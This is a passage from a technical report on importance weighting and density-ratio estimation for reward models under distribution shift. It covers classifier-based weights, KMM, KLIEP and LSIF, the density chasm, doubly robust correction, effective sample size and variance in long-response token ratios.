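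Estimating the two densities separately can still be good enough for some purposes. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) used labelled feedback to estimate an average over deployment, such as a model's error rate. Their algorithm divides the estimated deployment density by the estimated feedback density and discards every feedback example whose ratio exceeds a threshold $B$. They proved that the resulting average is accurate if few deployment cases have ratios near or above $B$ and both density estimates are close to the truth. The feedback estimate must be about $B$ times more precise than the deployment estimate. Because the discarded examples are the ones most under-represented in the feedback, the guarantee covers the overall average but does not ensure accuracy on those cases in particular.

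### Turning a classifier into weights

A classifier avoids estimating either density. The developer mixes $n_{\text{fb}}$ feedback examples with $n_{\text{dep}}$ target examples, labels each by its origin, and trains a model to predict the label. For an example $x$, the ideal classifier outputs

$$P(\text{dep} \mid x) = \frac{n_{\text{dep}}\,p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{n_{\text{dep}}\,p_{\text{dep}}(x) + n_{\text{fb}}\,p_{\text{fb}}(x)}$$

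Dividing this by the probability of the other label gives the odds, in which the denominators cancel. Rearranging then gives the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{fb}}(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{fb}}}{n_{\text{dep}}} \cdot \frac{P(\text{dep} \mid x)}{1 - P(\text{dep} \mid x)}$$

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 feedback examples and 1,000 target examples, and it assigns a prompt a 25% probability of coming from the target set. The odds are one to three, and multiplying them by 10, the ratio of feedback to target examples, gives a weight of about 3.3.

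The formula needs correct probabilities, not just a correct ranking of the examples. With equal sample sizes, an overconfident classifier whose log odds are all twice as large as they should be outputs 90% where the true probability is 75%, and 10% where it is 25%. The ranking stays the same, but a weight of 3 becomes 9 and a weight of one third becomes one ninth. Errors matter most near certainty, where moving from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the weight by about ten.

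Autenrieth and colleagues avoid this sensitivity by using the probabilities only to sort examples into five groups. They train a separate model on the feedback in each group and apply it to the target examples in the same group. An old result in statistics suggests that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions. But the group most typical of deployment may contain very little feedback. In that case, they add feedback from neighbouring groups, which brings back some of the bias.

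Classifiers are a popular way to estimate weights, but Adil and Błasiok found no earlier proof that covered the whole procedure, from training the classifier to the final estimate. They gave one for logistic regression when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the Gaussian or Poisson. The number of examples their bound requires grows with the inverse eighth power of the error, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. This is a worst case, and the procedure may perform much better in practice.

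### Fitting the ratio directly

Three older methods estimate the ratio without a classifier. Here $z_i$ denotes the features of the feedback examples and $z'_j$ denotes those of the target examples.

Kernel mean matching (KMM) chooses one weight per feedback example so that the weighted feedback resembles the target sample. It relies on a kernel $k(z,z')$, a similarity score that is typically near one for almost identical examples and near zero for very different ones. The weights minimise

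$$\sum_{i,l} w_i w_l\, k(z_i, z_l) \;-\; 2\,\frac{n_{\text{fb}}}{n_{\text{dep}}}\sum_{i,j} w_i\, k(z_i, z'_j)$$

subject to being non-negative and averaging about one. The second term favours feedback that resembles the target sample, and the first stops the weights from piling up on near-copies of one prompt. The output is a list of weights for the existing feedback, with no formula for the weight of a new comparison.

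The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) produces a formula for the weight, a sum of smooth bumps centred on target examples, $g(z) = \sum_l \beta_l \psi_l(z)$, with non-negative heights $\beta_l$. It chooses the heights to maximise the average of $\log g$ over the target sample while keeping the average of $g$ over the feedback equal to one. This minimises the KL divergence from the deployment distribution to the reweighted feedback distribution.

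Least-squares importance fitting uses the same bumps but minimises the squared error of the weights, which seems impossible when the true weights $w$ are unknown. Expanding the square solves the problem:

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}\big[(w-g)^2\big] = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[g] + \text{constant}$$

The middle term comes from the importance weighting identity, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[g]$, and the constant does not depend on $g$. The two remaining averages can be estimated from samples alone. In the earlier example, feedback is 80% chat and 20% coding, while deployment is 40% chat and 60% coding. The developer would minimise $\tfrac12(0.8 g_{\text{chat}}^2 + 0.2 g_{\text{code}}^2) - (0.4 g_{\text{chat}} + 0.6 g_{\text{code}})$, which gives the correct weights of 0.5 for chat and 3 for coding.

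The unconstrained version, uLSIF, allows negative heights and finds the solution by solving a single set of linear equations. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) also gives an exact formula for the error on each example when it is left out of the fit. A developer can therefore choose settings such as the width of the bumps with little computation and without knowing any true weights. However, some estimated weights can be negative, and the developer has to set them to zero.

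In 2012, Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed that all these methods, including logistic regression, fit the same ratio and differ in how they penalise errors. The penalties are all Bregman divergences, and *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the divergence for each method. Estimating a true weight of 10 as 5 is penalised 25 times as heavily as estimating a true weight of 1 as 2 under least squares, about 6 times as heavily under KLIEP's divergence, and only about twice as heavily under logistic regression. A classifier is therefore penalised comparatively little for getting large weights wrong.

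Zhang and colleagues also proved that the average absolute error of the weights bounds the harm to the final model. Many small errors are tolerable, but one enormous weight can dominate that average. They mainly study a deployment distribution that keeps changing, with only one new example at each step. Estimates are noisy if they use only the latest examples and out of date if they use all past ones. Their method therefore runs several estimators with different lengths of history and combines them according to how well each has performed.

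### Keeping the ratio bounded

Weights can grow without limit even when overlap holds. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If feedback is uniform between 0 and 1 and deployment has density $-\log x$, the weight is also $-\log x$, which goes to infinity as $x$ approaches zero. Much of the earlier theory assumed either that the weights had a maximum or that they were known exactly.

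The relative density ratio replaces the denominator with a mixture of the two distributions:

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{dep}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{fb}}(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + 1 - \alpha}$$

The denominator is at least $\alpha\,p_{\text{dep}}(x)$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a weight of 3 becomes 2.5, 60 becomes 8.7, and 1,000 becomes 9.9. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) introduced this version because it is always smoother than the ordinary ratio and so easier to estimate.

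These weights are biased when applied to the original feedback, because they undercount the kinds of comparisons it lacks most. But they are exact for a pool in which a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons comes from deployment. If a developer can collect a tenth of the pool's comparisons on fresh user prompts, no weight needs to exceed 10.

Liu and colleagues estimate the relative ratio, cap the estimate slightly below $1/\alpha$, and convert it to a weight with $w = (1-\alpha)w_\alpha/(1-\alpha w_\alpha)$. The cap is essential because the conversion is very sensitive near the limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a relative ratio of 9.9 corresponds to a weight of 891 and one of 9.8 to a weight of 441, so an error of 1% halves the weight. They proved that the method converges at close to the best possible rate for a class of kernel regression methods. The proof assumes covariate shift, a smooth relative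 ratio, and very large weights rare enough that the weights raised to some power greater than two have a finite average.

### The density chasm

A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when overlap is weak. Let feedback follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and deployment follow one with mean 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true weight is $e^{6x-18}$. Only about 13 of 10,000 feedback points fall above the midpoint of 3, where 99.9% of the deployment distribution lies.

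With equal samples, the correct classifier has log odds of $6x - 18$. Two others, with log odds of $3x - 9$ and $12x - 36$, also switch from one label to the other at 3. All three are therefore right 99.87% of the time, but they imply completely different weights:

| Position | Feedback beyond it | Deployment beyond it | True weight | Weight if the slope is 3 | Weight if the slope is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
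| 3 | 0.13% | 99.87% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 97.7% | 403 | 20 | 163,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 50% | 66 million | 8,100 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The few points near the boundary determine the slope, because the classifier's loss on all the others is almost zero. With 10,000 examples from each distribution, logistic regression would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.5. The weight at 4 would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 and the weight at 6 by a factor of nearly 5, even though logistic regression has exactly the right form for this problem. A more flexible classifier could do far worse, because if it separates the two samples perfectly, nothing in the data limits its confidence, and every feedback example can get a weight close to zero.

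Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this failure the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, it appeared when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The divergence in the Gaussian example is $6^2/2 = 18$ nats, just below that level. Collecting more data is an inefficient way to reduce the error, which fell only linearly in their simplest test while the sample size grew exponentially.

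Small shifts across many features can add up to a total shift of six standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation contributes half a nat, so 40 independent features that each shift by that much reach 20 nats. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, although many of these are correlated. GPT-5.2 recognised the hand-written evaluations as tests at least 98.9% of the time, which is a similar warning sign. When a classifier can tell two sets of prompts apart that easily, a developer should not trust the weights it implies.

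### Crossing the gap in small steps

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate distributions and estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours. In the Gaussian example, a developer could place distributions at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each step has a divergence of only half a nat, and neighbours overlap so heavily that a classifier makes many informative mistakes. The ratio for the step from mean $k$ to mean $k+1$ is $e^{x-k-1/2}$, and multiplying the six of them gives back the original ratio:

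$$\prod_{k=0}^{5} e^{\,x-k-1/2} = e^{\,6x-18}$$

In their one-dimensional test comparing a very narrow Gaussian with a broad one, this telescoping method was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000.

Rhodes and colleagues build the intermediate distributions by blending randomly paired examples from the two end distributions, either by taking weighted sums or by combining some features of one example with the remaining features of the other. When they modelled images of handwritten digits, blending the raw pixels gave a worse fit than blending in a transformed space, although it still beat a single classifier. A blend of two prompt embeddings may not correspond to anything a person could write.

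The classifiers must also work outside their training data, because each is trained on only two neighbouring distributions but the final product uses all of them at every point. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments and called for more analysis. Errors can also accumulate. If six ratios are each 20% too high, their product is about three times the true value. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the separate classifiers with one multi-class classifier trained on all the distributions together.

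Telescoping improves the estimate of the ratio but doesn't increase the overlap between the two distributions. In the Gaussian example, the correct weight for a feedback point at 6 is 66 million, but a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no such point. Even exact weights would give very noisy results in this example.

### Missing prompts and missing features

No estimator can correct for a complete lack of overlap, and Adil and Błasiok point out that this would be true even if the developer knew both distributions exactly. Correct weights would still reveal the problem, because they average one over the feedback when overlap holds and less when it fails. If tax law makes up 10% of deployment and never occurs in the feedback, they average 0.9. This shortfall doesn't show up with KMM and KLIEP because they force the average to one, or very close to it, which spreads the missing tenth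 over unrelated prompts. A classifier is more useful here because the target prompts it most confidently identifies as deployment are the ones that need new feedback.

The choice of features can hide a shift completely. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, proved that a ratio computed on features equals the true ratio if the feature map is fixed, deterministic and invertible, which means that different examples never share the same features. When several examples do share features, they all receive the average of their true weights:

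$$w(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}\big[w(x) \mid \text{features of } x = z\big]$$

Suppose questions about medication doses are equally common in feedback and deployment, but people in crisis ask 5% of them in feedback and 20% in deployment. The correct weights are 4 for people in crisis and 0.84 for everyone else. An embedding that captures only the topic gives every one of these questions a weight of $0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.84 = 1$, so the weights miss the shift. An embedding that omits intent would likewise miss a change in the proportion of researchers to attackers asking about the same software flaw. In both cases, the better response may depend on what the embedding leaves out, in which case the covariate-shift assumption also fails.

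Adding features is only a partial solution. A richer embedding may capture signs of distress, but it also captures formatting, slang and references to recent events, which make the two samples easier to tell apart without affecting which response is better. These differences push the weights to extremes and can open a density chasm. The best features for weighting both influence people's judgements and differ between feedback and deployment. Identifying them requires knowledge of the users beyond what the two samples contain. Even a perfect embedding of a conversation will not help if nothing in the conversation reveals that the user is vulnerable.

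### Estimating weights during training

A neural network learns useful features as it trains, so a developer might estimate the importance weights using features from the model that the weights are meant to improve. Fang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because estimating good weights requires a well-trained network, which in turn requires good weights to train. Features from a network trained without importance weights are biased toward the original data.

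Dynamic importance weighting alternates between estimating the weights and training the network. For each small batch, the algorithm runs the current network on some training examples and some target examples, computes the loss on each, and uses kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the two sets of losses match. It then updates the network with the weighted losses. A variant matches the network's internal features instead. Because the loss depends on the label as well as the input, the method can respond to changes in judgements, but it needs a labelled target sample.

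Fang and colleagues tested dynamic weighting on image classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they corrupted 40% of the training labels at random and used 1,000 correctly labelled images as the target sample. Kernel mean matching on the raw images reached 44% accuracy, matching losses from a network trained in advance reached 76%, and dynamic weighting reached 80%. The benefit was much smaller when the labels were correct and only the mix of categories changed. When some kinds of clothing were 100 times rarer than others in the training data, accuracy was 84.0% with dynamic weighting and 83.5% with no weighting, a difference well within the variation between runs.

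The method suits label noise because wrong labels cause conspicuously high losses. A shift in prompts may not affect the losses in this way. If the model has the same loss on a casual question and on one from a person in crisis, the two get the same weight, even if their true ratios are very different. Fang and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that many sets of weights can match the losses and that they want good classification, not the true ratio. A reward model's developer can accept it too if the target sample represents every important group, but the resulting weights are not a reliable description of how use has changed.

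Solving the KMM problem fully for every batch is slow. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from each example's previous weight and usually take a single step toward the solution, since the next network update will change the problem anyway. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million images, this cut the training time per pass through the data by more than 95%. With 40% of the labels corrupted, accuracy was 57.7% without weights and 65.9% with the KLIEP version.

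The accelerated method also works with other estimators, and on CIFAR-10 the choice mattered most when the target sample was tiny:

| Target examples | Original method (KMM) | Accelerated, KMM | Accelerated, KLIEP | Accelerated, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.0% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 65.0% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| 1,000 | 85.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Ten examples were enough for KLIEP because the method only had to separate correct labels from random ones, but ten user prompts could not represent the range of what people ask a chatbot. All of these experiments used images, although Lodkaew and colleagues had already adapted dynamic weighting to DPO.

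### Combining weights with predicted judgements

Doubly robust correction adds a second source of information, so that the result no longer depends entirely on the weights. The developer trains an auxiliary model to predict judgements and applies it to the target prompts, for which no human judgements exist. Let $L_i$ be the reward model's actual loss on feedback example $i$, and $\hat L(x)$ the loss it would have if the predicted judgement were correct. In outline, the estimate of deployment loss that Kato and colleagues use is

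$$\hat R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_{\text{dep}}}\sum_j \hat L(x'_j)}_{\text{predicted loss on target prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_{\text{fb}}}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\big[L_i - \hat L(x_i)\big]}_{\text{weighted correction from feedback}}$$

The correction averages out to zero if the predictions are right, whatever the weights are, and it removes any error the predictions introduced if the weights are right.

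In the chat and coding example, the longer answer wins 70% of the time in chat and 30% in coding, so its true win rate in deployment is 46%. If an auxiliary model wrongly predicts 60% everywhere, the correct weights give a correction of $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 3 \times 0.3 = -0.14$, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 46%. When both the weights and the predictions are partly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. If the estimated weights are 0.75 for chat and 2 for coding, and the predictions are 65% and 40%, weighting alone gives 54%, prediction alone gives 50%, and the combination gives 49%. If both are badly wrong, the combined estimate may be badly wrong too.

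Kato and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 labelled training points and 500 unlabelled test points. They fitted a straight-line model to a curved relationship. Its mean squared error was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with estimated weights and 3.1 with the doubly robust correction. When they gave the model the correct curved form, all three methods had errors between 1.0 and 1.1, with the doubly robust one slightly worse than the others. A flexible kernel regression without weights also had an error of about 1.0.

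This last result weakens the case for the method, because the flexible regression is the kind of model that supplies the correction's predictions. Kato and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to it. A developer who has an accurate judge could use its judgements directly. The correction is more useful when the judge is too slow or expensive to serve as the reward model, or when its errors need checking against human feedback.

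The theory still assumes covariate shift, overlap and an upper limit on the ratio. If people's judgements change, an auxiliary model trained on the old ones will repeat them, and weights based only on prompts and responses cannot detect the change. The protection also depends on the weights and the auxiliary model not failing together, and if both use the same topic embedding, a failure in one is likely to come with a failure in the other. In the medication example, the weights would not reflect the larger share of people in crisis, and the predicted judgements would not reflect these people's need for a different answer.

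## How much does weighting increase variance?

If every weight is exactly right, the weighted average of the losses is correct on average, but it depends heavily on the few examples with large weights. Another sample of feedback would contain different ones, so the weighted average varies more between samples than an ordinary average over the same number of comparisons.

### Effective sample size

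The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals $n$ when all $n$ weights are the same. If $k$ examples share one weight and the rest have a weight of zero, it equals $k$, as Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) note in *Importance Sampling*. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives a short derivation of its share of the data. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $n^2$ turns the sums into averages, and correct weights average one over the feedback distribution, so for large samples

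$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]} = \frac{1}{1+\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

The chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the weights typically are from one. It is zero only if the feedback and deployment distributions are identical.

Suppose one group of users provides 95% of the feedback and another provides 5%, but each makes up half of deployment. The weights are 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 and 0.50/0.05 = 10. The mean squared weight is $0.95 \times 0.53^2 + 0.05 \times 10^2 \approx 5.3$, so 10,000 weighted labels give about as precise an estimate as 1,900 unweighted labels. Unlimited extra labels from the common group would raise this only to 2,000, because half of the weighted average would still come from the rare group's 500 labels. In the earlier example with chat and coding, the weights are 0.5 and 3, so 10,000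 weighted labels are equivalent to 5,000 unweighted ones.

Whether the added variance is acceptable depends on how much bias weighting removes. Suppose a reward model misranks 10% of the common group's comparisons and 30% of the rare group's, so that its error rate in deployment is 20%. The unweighted average over 10,000 comparisons is about 11%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The weighted average is centred on 20%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Weighting is clearly better here. With fewer than about 170 comparisons, however, the extra noise would matter more than the bias, and the unweighted average would typically be closer to 20%.

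The effective sample size is only an approximate guide to the noise. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says to use it only when the quantity being averaged is weakly correlated with the weights. In the example, errors are more common in the heavily weighted group, so the standard error of 0.9 points calculated from an effective sample size of 1,900 is too low.

The effective sample size can also overstate how much weighting increases variance in training. The earlier reward model with separate length parameters for chat and coding learned the same parameters with and without weights, so weighting added no variance to them even though it halved the effective sample size. Weighting increases the variance of parameters that several groups share, which are also the ones it can improve.

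### Log-normal weights

When feedback and deployment differ in many small ways, the logarithm of the weight, $\log w$, is often roughly normal. Let its variance be $s^2$. Because the weights average one over the feedback, $\log w$ has mean $-s^2/2$ and the mean squared weight is $e^{s^2}$. The effective share of the data is therefore $e^{-s^2}$.

The KL divergence from the deployment distribution to the feedback distribution is the average of $\log w$ over deployment. In this case it equals $s^2/2$, so the effective share is $e^{-2\text{KL}}$. The effective share is 14% at a divergence of one nat, 0.25% at three nats, and about two billionths at 10 nats.

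Other kinds of weights can leave a larger effective share, but the KL divergence limits how large it can be. Agapiou and colleagues give the inequality $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2] \ge e^{\text{KL}}$, so at 10 nats the effective share cannot exceed one in 22,000, whatever the shape of the distributions.

### Why ratios over whole responses become extreme

Long responses can easily produce a shift as large as ten nats. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The ratio between two models' probabilities for a response is therefore also a product, with one factor per token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the factors are independent, the mean square of the ratio is the product of their mean squares.

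Suppose the deployed policy's probability for each token typically differs by 14% from that of the policy that wrote the feedback responses, so that the logarithm of each factor has a variance of 0.02. The effective share is then 82% over 10 tokens, 14% over 100, and two billionths over 1,000. A preference comparison contains two responses, so it reaches 1,000 tokens when each response is 500 tokens long.

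The number of tokens matters here because each token adds a similar shift. Agapiou and colleagues stress that high dimension alone does not ruin importance sampling, and that the required sample size can stay moderate if the two distributions barely differ in most dimensions. Two policies that differ only in how they open an answer would have manageable ratios even for very long answers.

Weighting by real token ratios can increase variance more than the log-normal formula predicts. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on responses from an out-of-date copy of itself, weighting each token separately. The effective share fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than predicted, because extreme ratios were more common than in a log-normal distribution. At the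 same step, the difference between this run and ordinary training first exceeded the difference between two ordinary runs.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar sequence with whole-response ratios. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using answers from versions of the model up to ten updates old. The effective sample size shrank first, then the policy moved abruptly away from the one that had written the answers, and its accuracy collapsed. This happened even though they had capped the weights at 8, the setting that delayed collapse longest among the capping and discarding methods they tried.

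Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids multiplying ratios across the response, but it corrects less of the shift. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), token ratios and whole-response ratios give unbiased estimates of different objectives. A token's ratio corrects the choice of that token given the text before it, but the earlier text still comes from the old policy (*FlashREINFORCE*, 2026). The remaining error grows with the drift summed over the whole response. A compromise is to weight each token by the product of the ratios up to that point. This usually has lower variance than using the whole product, but the variance still grows with length.

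### What the generalization bounds guarantee

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved limits on how far the weighted error on $n$ training examples can be from the true deployment error. They assume that the weights are known and that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds $M$, then for a model chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

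$$R \;\le\; \hat R_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the deployment error and $\hat R_w$ is the weighted error on the feedback. Choosing the best of $|H|$ models adds $\log|H|$ to each $\log(1/\delta)$.

The square-root term is the same as in an unweighted bound of the same form with $n/\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]$ examples, the effective sample size. The maximum weight $M$ appears only in a term that shrinks faster as data accumulate. For the groups at 95% and 5%, with 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on how much the true error exceeds the weighted error is 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if there were no shift.

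A lower bound confirms that the error does depend on the mean squared weight. If the set of candidate models includes one that is always wrong, and the weights vary enough relative to their maximum, then with a fixed positive probability the weighted error of some model is off by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]-1)/4n}$. In the example, this bound is about one percentage point.

Weights often have no maximum. For that case, Cortes and colleagues proved an error bound that requires only a finite second moment, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]$. This bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. They mention that a more complicated version of the bound shrinks faster.

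If feedback and deployment are both Gaussian, the second moment of the weights is finite when the feedback's standard deviation is more than about 71% of deployment's, and infinite otherwise. In an experiment with mixtures of Gaussians, weighted training succeeded when the feedback was 75% as wide as deployment. At 30%, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples, because the few feedback examples far from the centre had very large weights.

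More data helps only slowly when the weights are heavy-tailed. Agapiou and colleagues describe weights whose chance of exceeding a large value $v$ falls like $v^{-a}$, with $a$ between 1 and 2. The effective sample size then grows like $n^{a-1}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With $a = 1.5$, collecting a hundred times as many comparisons increases the effective sample size only tenfold.

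Liu and Ziebart (2017) say in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that real problems often fail to meet the finite-moment condition. If text length is limited and overlap holds, the second moment is finite because there are only finitely many possible comparisons. But it can still be so large that the guarantee is useless, as the token example shows. The bounds apply to a reward model's ranking errors but not directly to the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no upper bound.

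### How many comparisons are enough

The mean squared weight can be too pessimistic, because a handful of gigantic weights may account for most of it even when almost no deployment case has one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the required number of examples is roughly $e^{\text{KL}}$. If $n = e^{\text{KL}+t}$, the expected error in estimating the average of a quantity $f$ over deployment is at most

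$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[f^2]}\,\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_{\text{dep}}\big(\log w > \text{KL} + t/2\big)}\right)$$

Here $t$ has to be larger than the typical variation of $\log w$ among deployment cases. They also proved that when $n$ is smaller than $e^{\text{KL}}$ by a correspondingly large factor, the weighted average of even the constant 1 will probably be wrong.

For log-normal weights and a divergence of 10 nats, $e^{\text{KL}}$ is about 22,000, while the mean squared weight is 485 million. The gap is wide because $\log w$ has a standard deviation of 4.5, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the weight by about 90.

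Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate converges as problems and samples grow if and only if the weight of a random deployment case, divided by $n$, tends to zero. This explains why 22,000 comparisons would be too few. Half of the deployment distribution has weights above 22,000, and a sample of 22,000 has only an 8% chance of containing any of those cases. Cases with weights above 100 million make up only 3% of deployment, so 100 million comparisons would leave out little of the deployment distribution.

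Rare events need a separate calculation, because an estimate with an error of 0.1 percentage points is useless for something that happens 0.01% of the time. To keep the relative error small, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the deployment distribution in the KL divergence with the distribution of the rare cases alone. If feedback matches deployment, an event with a frequency of 0.01% requires many more than 10,000 comparisons. If the same kinds of cases make up 1% of the feedback, it requires many more than 100. A shift between feedback and deployment can therefore help when it makes the cases of interest more common in the feedback.

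### When low variance is misleading

The variance of the weighted losses in the sample is an unreliable substitute for a developer who doesn't know these divergences, because the sample may not yet include the examples whose weights cause most of the variance.

With the groups at 95% and 5%, a sample of 20 comparisons has a 36% chance of containing nobody from the rare group. Every weight is then 0.53, and the effective sample size is 20, the maximum, although half of deployment is missing from the sample. The only sign of the problem is the average weight, which is 0.53 when it should be close to one.

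Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin tosses to demonstrate the problem. Each feedback example is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and each deployment example is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A typical feedback example has 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016. An example with 70 heads has a weight of 3,700, but there is only a 4% chance that any of 1,000 feedback examples has 70 or more heads. Nearly all the observed weights are therefore close to zero, and so are their average and their spread. In simulations with up to a million examples, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small, which made the estimates look more accurate than they were.

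They also proved that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which a test based on observed variance will very probably report success, whatever the two distributions are. Some pairs of distributions need far more data than that, so the test cannot be valid in general. For a tolerance of 0.1, however, the sample size in the proof is about $10^{303}$, so the coin example is more relevant in practice.

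As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. Success would be a share below some threshold, such as 1%. This check detects the problem with the coins, but they give a case where it fails. Suppose a million kinds of prompt are equally common in feedback, and one of them makes up half of deployment. A sample of 10,000 comparisons will almost certainly miss that kind. All the weights will then be 0.5, so the largest will be only 0.01% of the total.

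The target sample offers a better check, since it comes from deployment. The average weight of deployment examples equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w^2]$, by the same identity that justifies importance weighting. A developer can compute weights for the target examples and compare them with the number of feedback comparisons. In the example with a million kinds of prompt, half of the target examples would have a weight of about 500,000, far more than the 10,000 comparisons. The check requires an estimator that can assign weights to new examples, such as a classifier, and it is only as accurate as that estimator's largest weights.

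### Reducing variance by accepting bias

The remedies replace the correct weights $w$ with less extreme weights $u$. Cortes and colleagues split the resulting error into a bias of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[(w-u)\,\ell]$ and a variance term that grows with the mean square of $u$. The table applies three such remedies to the two groups, with 10,000 comparisons and a true deployment error rate of 20%. The last two columns use weights rescaled to average one.

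| Weights | Common group | Rare group | Effective sample size | Rare group's share of the total weight | Expected estimate of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 11.0% |
| Flattened (square root) | 0.73 | 3.16 | 7,200 | 19% | 13.7% |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.53 | 3 | 5,900 | 23% | 14.6% |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.55 | 5.26 | 3,700 | 33% | 16.7% |
| Exact | 0.53 | 10 | 1,900 | 50% | 20.0% |

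With only two groups, the methods are interchangeable, because only the ratio of the two weights matters and each method can produce any ratio in between. The methods differ when the weights take many values.

Flattening raises every weight to a power $a$ between zero and one. It preserves the order of the weights, but it changes moderate weights as well as extreme ones and biases the estimate toward whatever was common in the feedback. For log-normal weights, flattening raises the effective share from $e^{-s^2}$ to $e^{-a^2s^2}$. At 10 nats, taking square roots raises the share from two billionths to 0.7%. Shimodaira's compromise between weighted and unweighted fitting uses such powers, and researchers have also flattened weights when training reward models under response shift.

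A much stronger form of flattening uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, which is their product raised to the power $1/T$ for a response of $T$ tokens. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows that if the logarithm of each token's ratio lies between $-L$ and $L$, the geometric mean stays between $e^{-L}$ and $e^{L}$ at any length, while the product can range from $e^{-LT}$ to $e^{LT}$. But in the example with 1,000 tokens, the geometric means would typically differ by less than 1%, so using them as importance weights would leave nearly all of the response shift uncorrected.

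If a tenth of the 10,000 labels came from deployment, the relative weights in the table would be unbiased and the effective sample size would be about 3,400.

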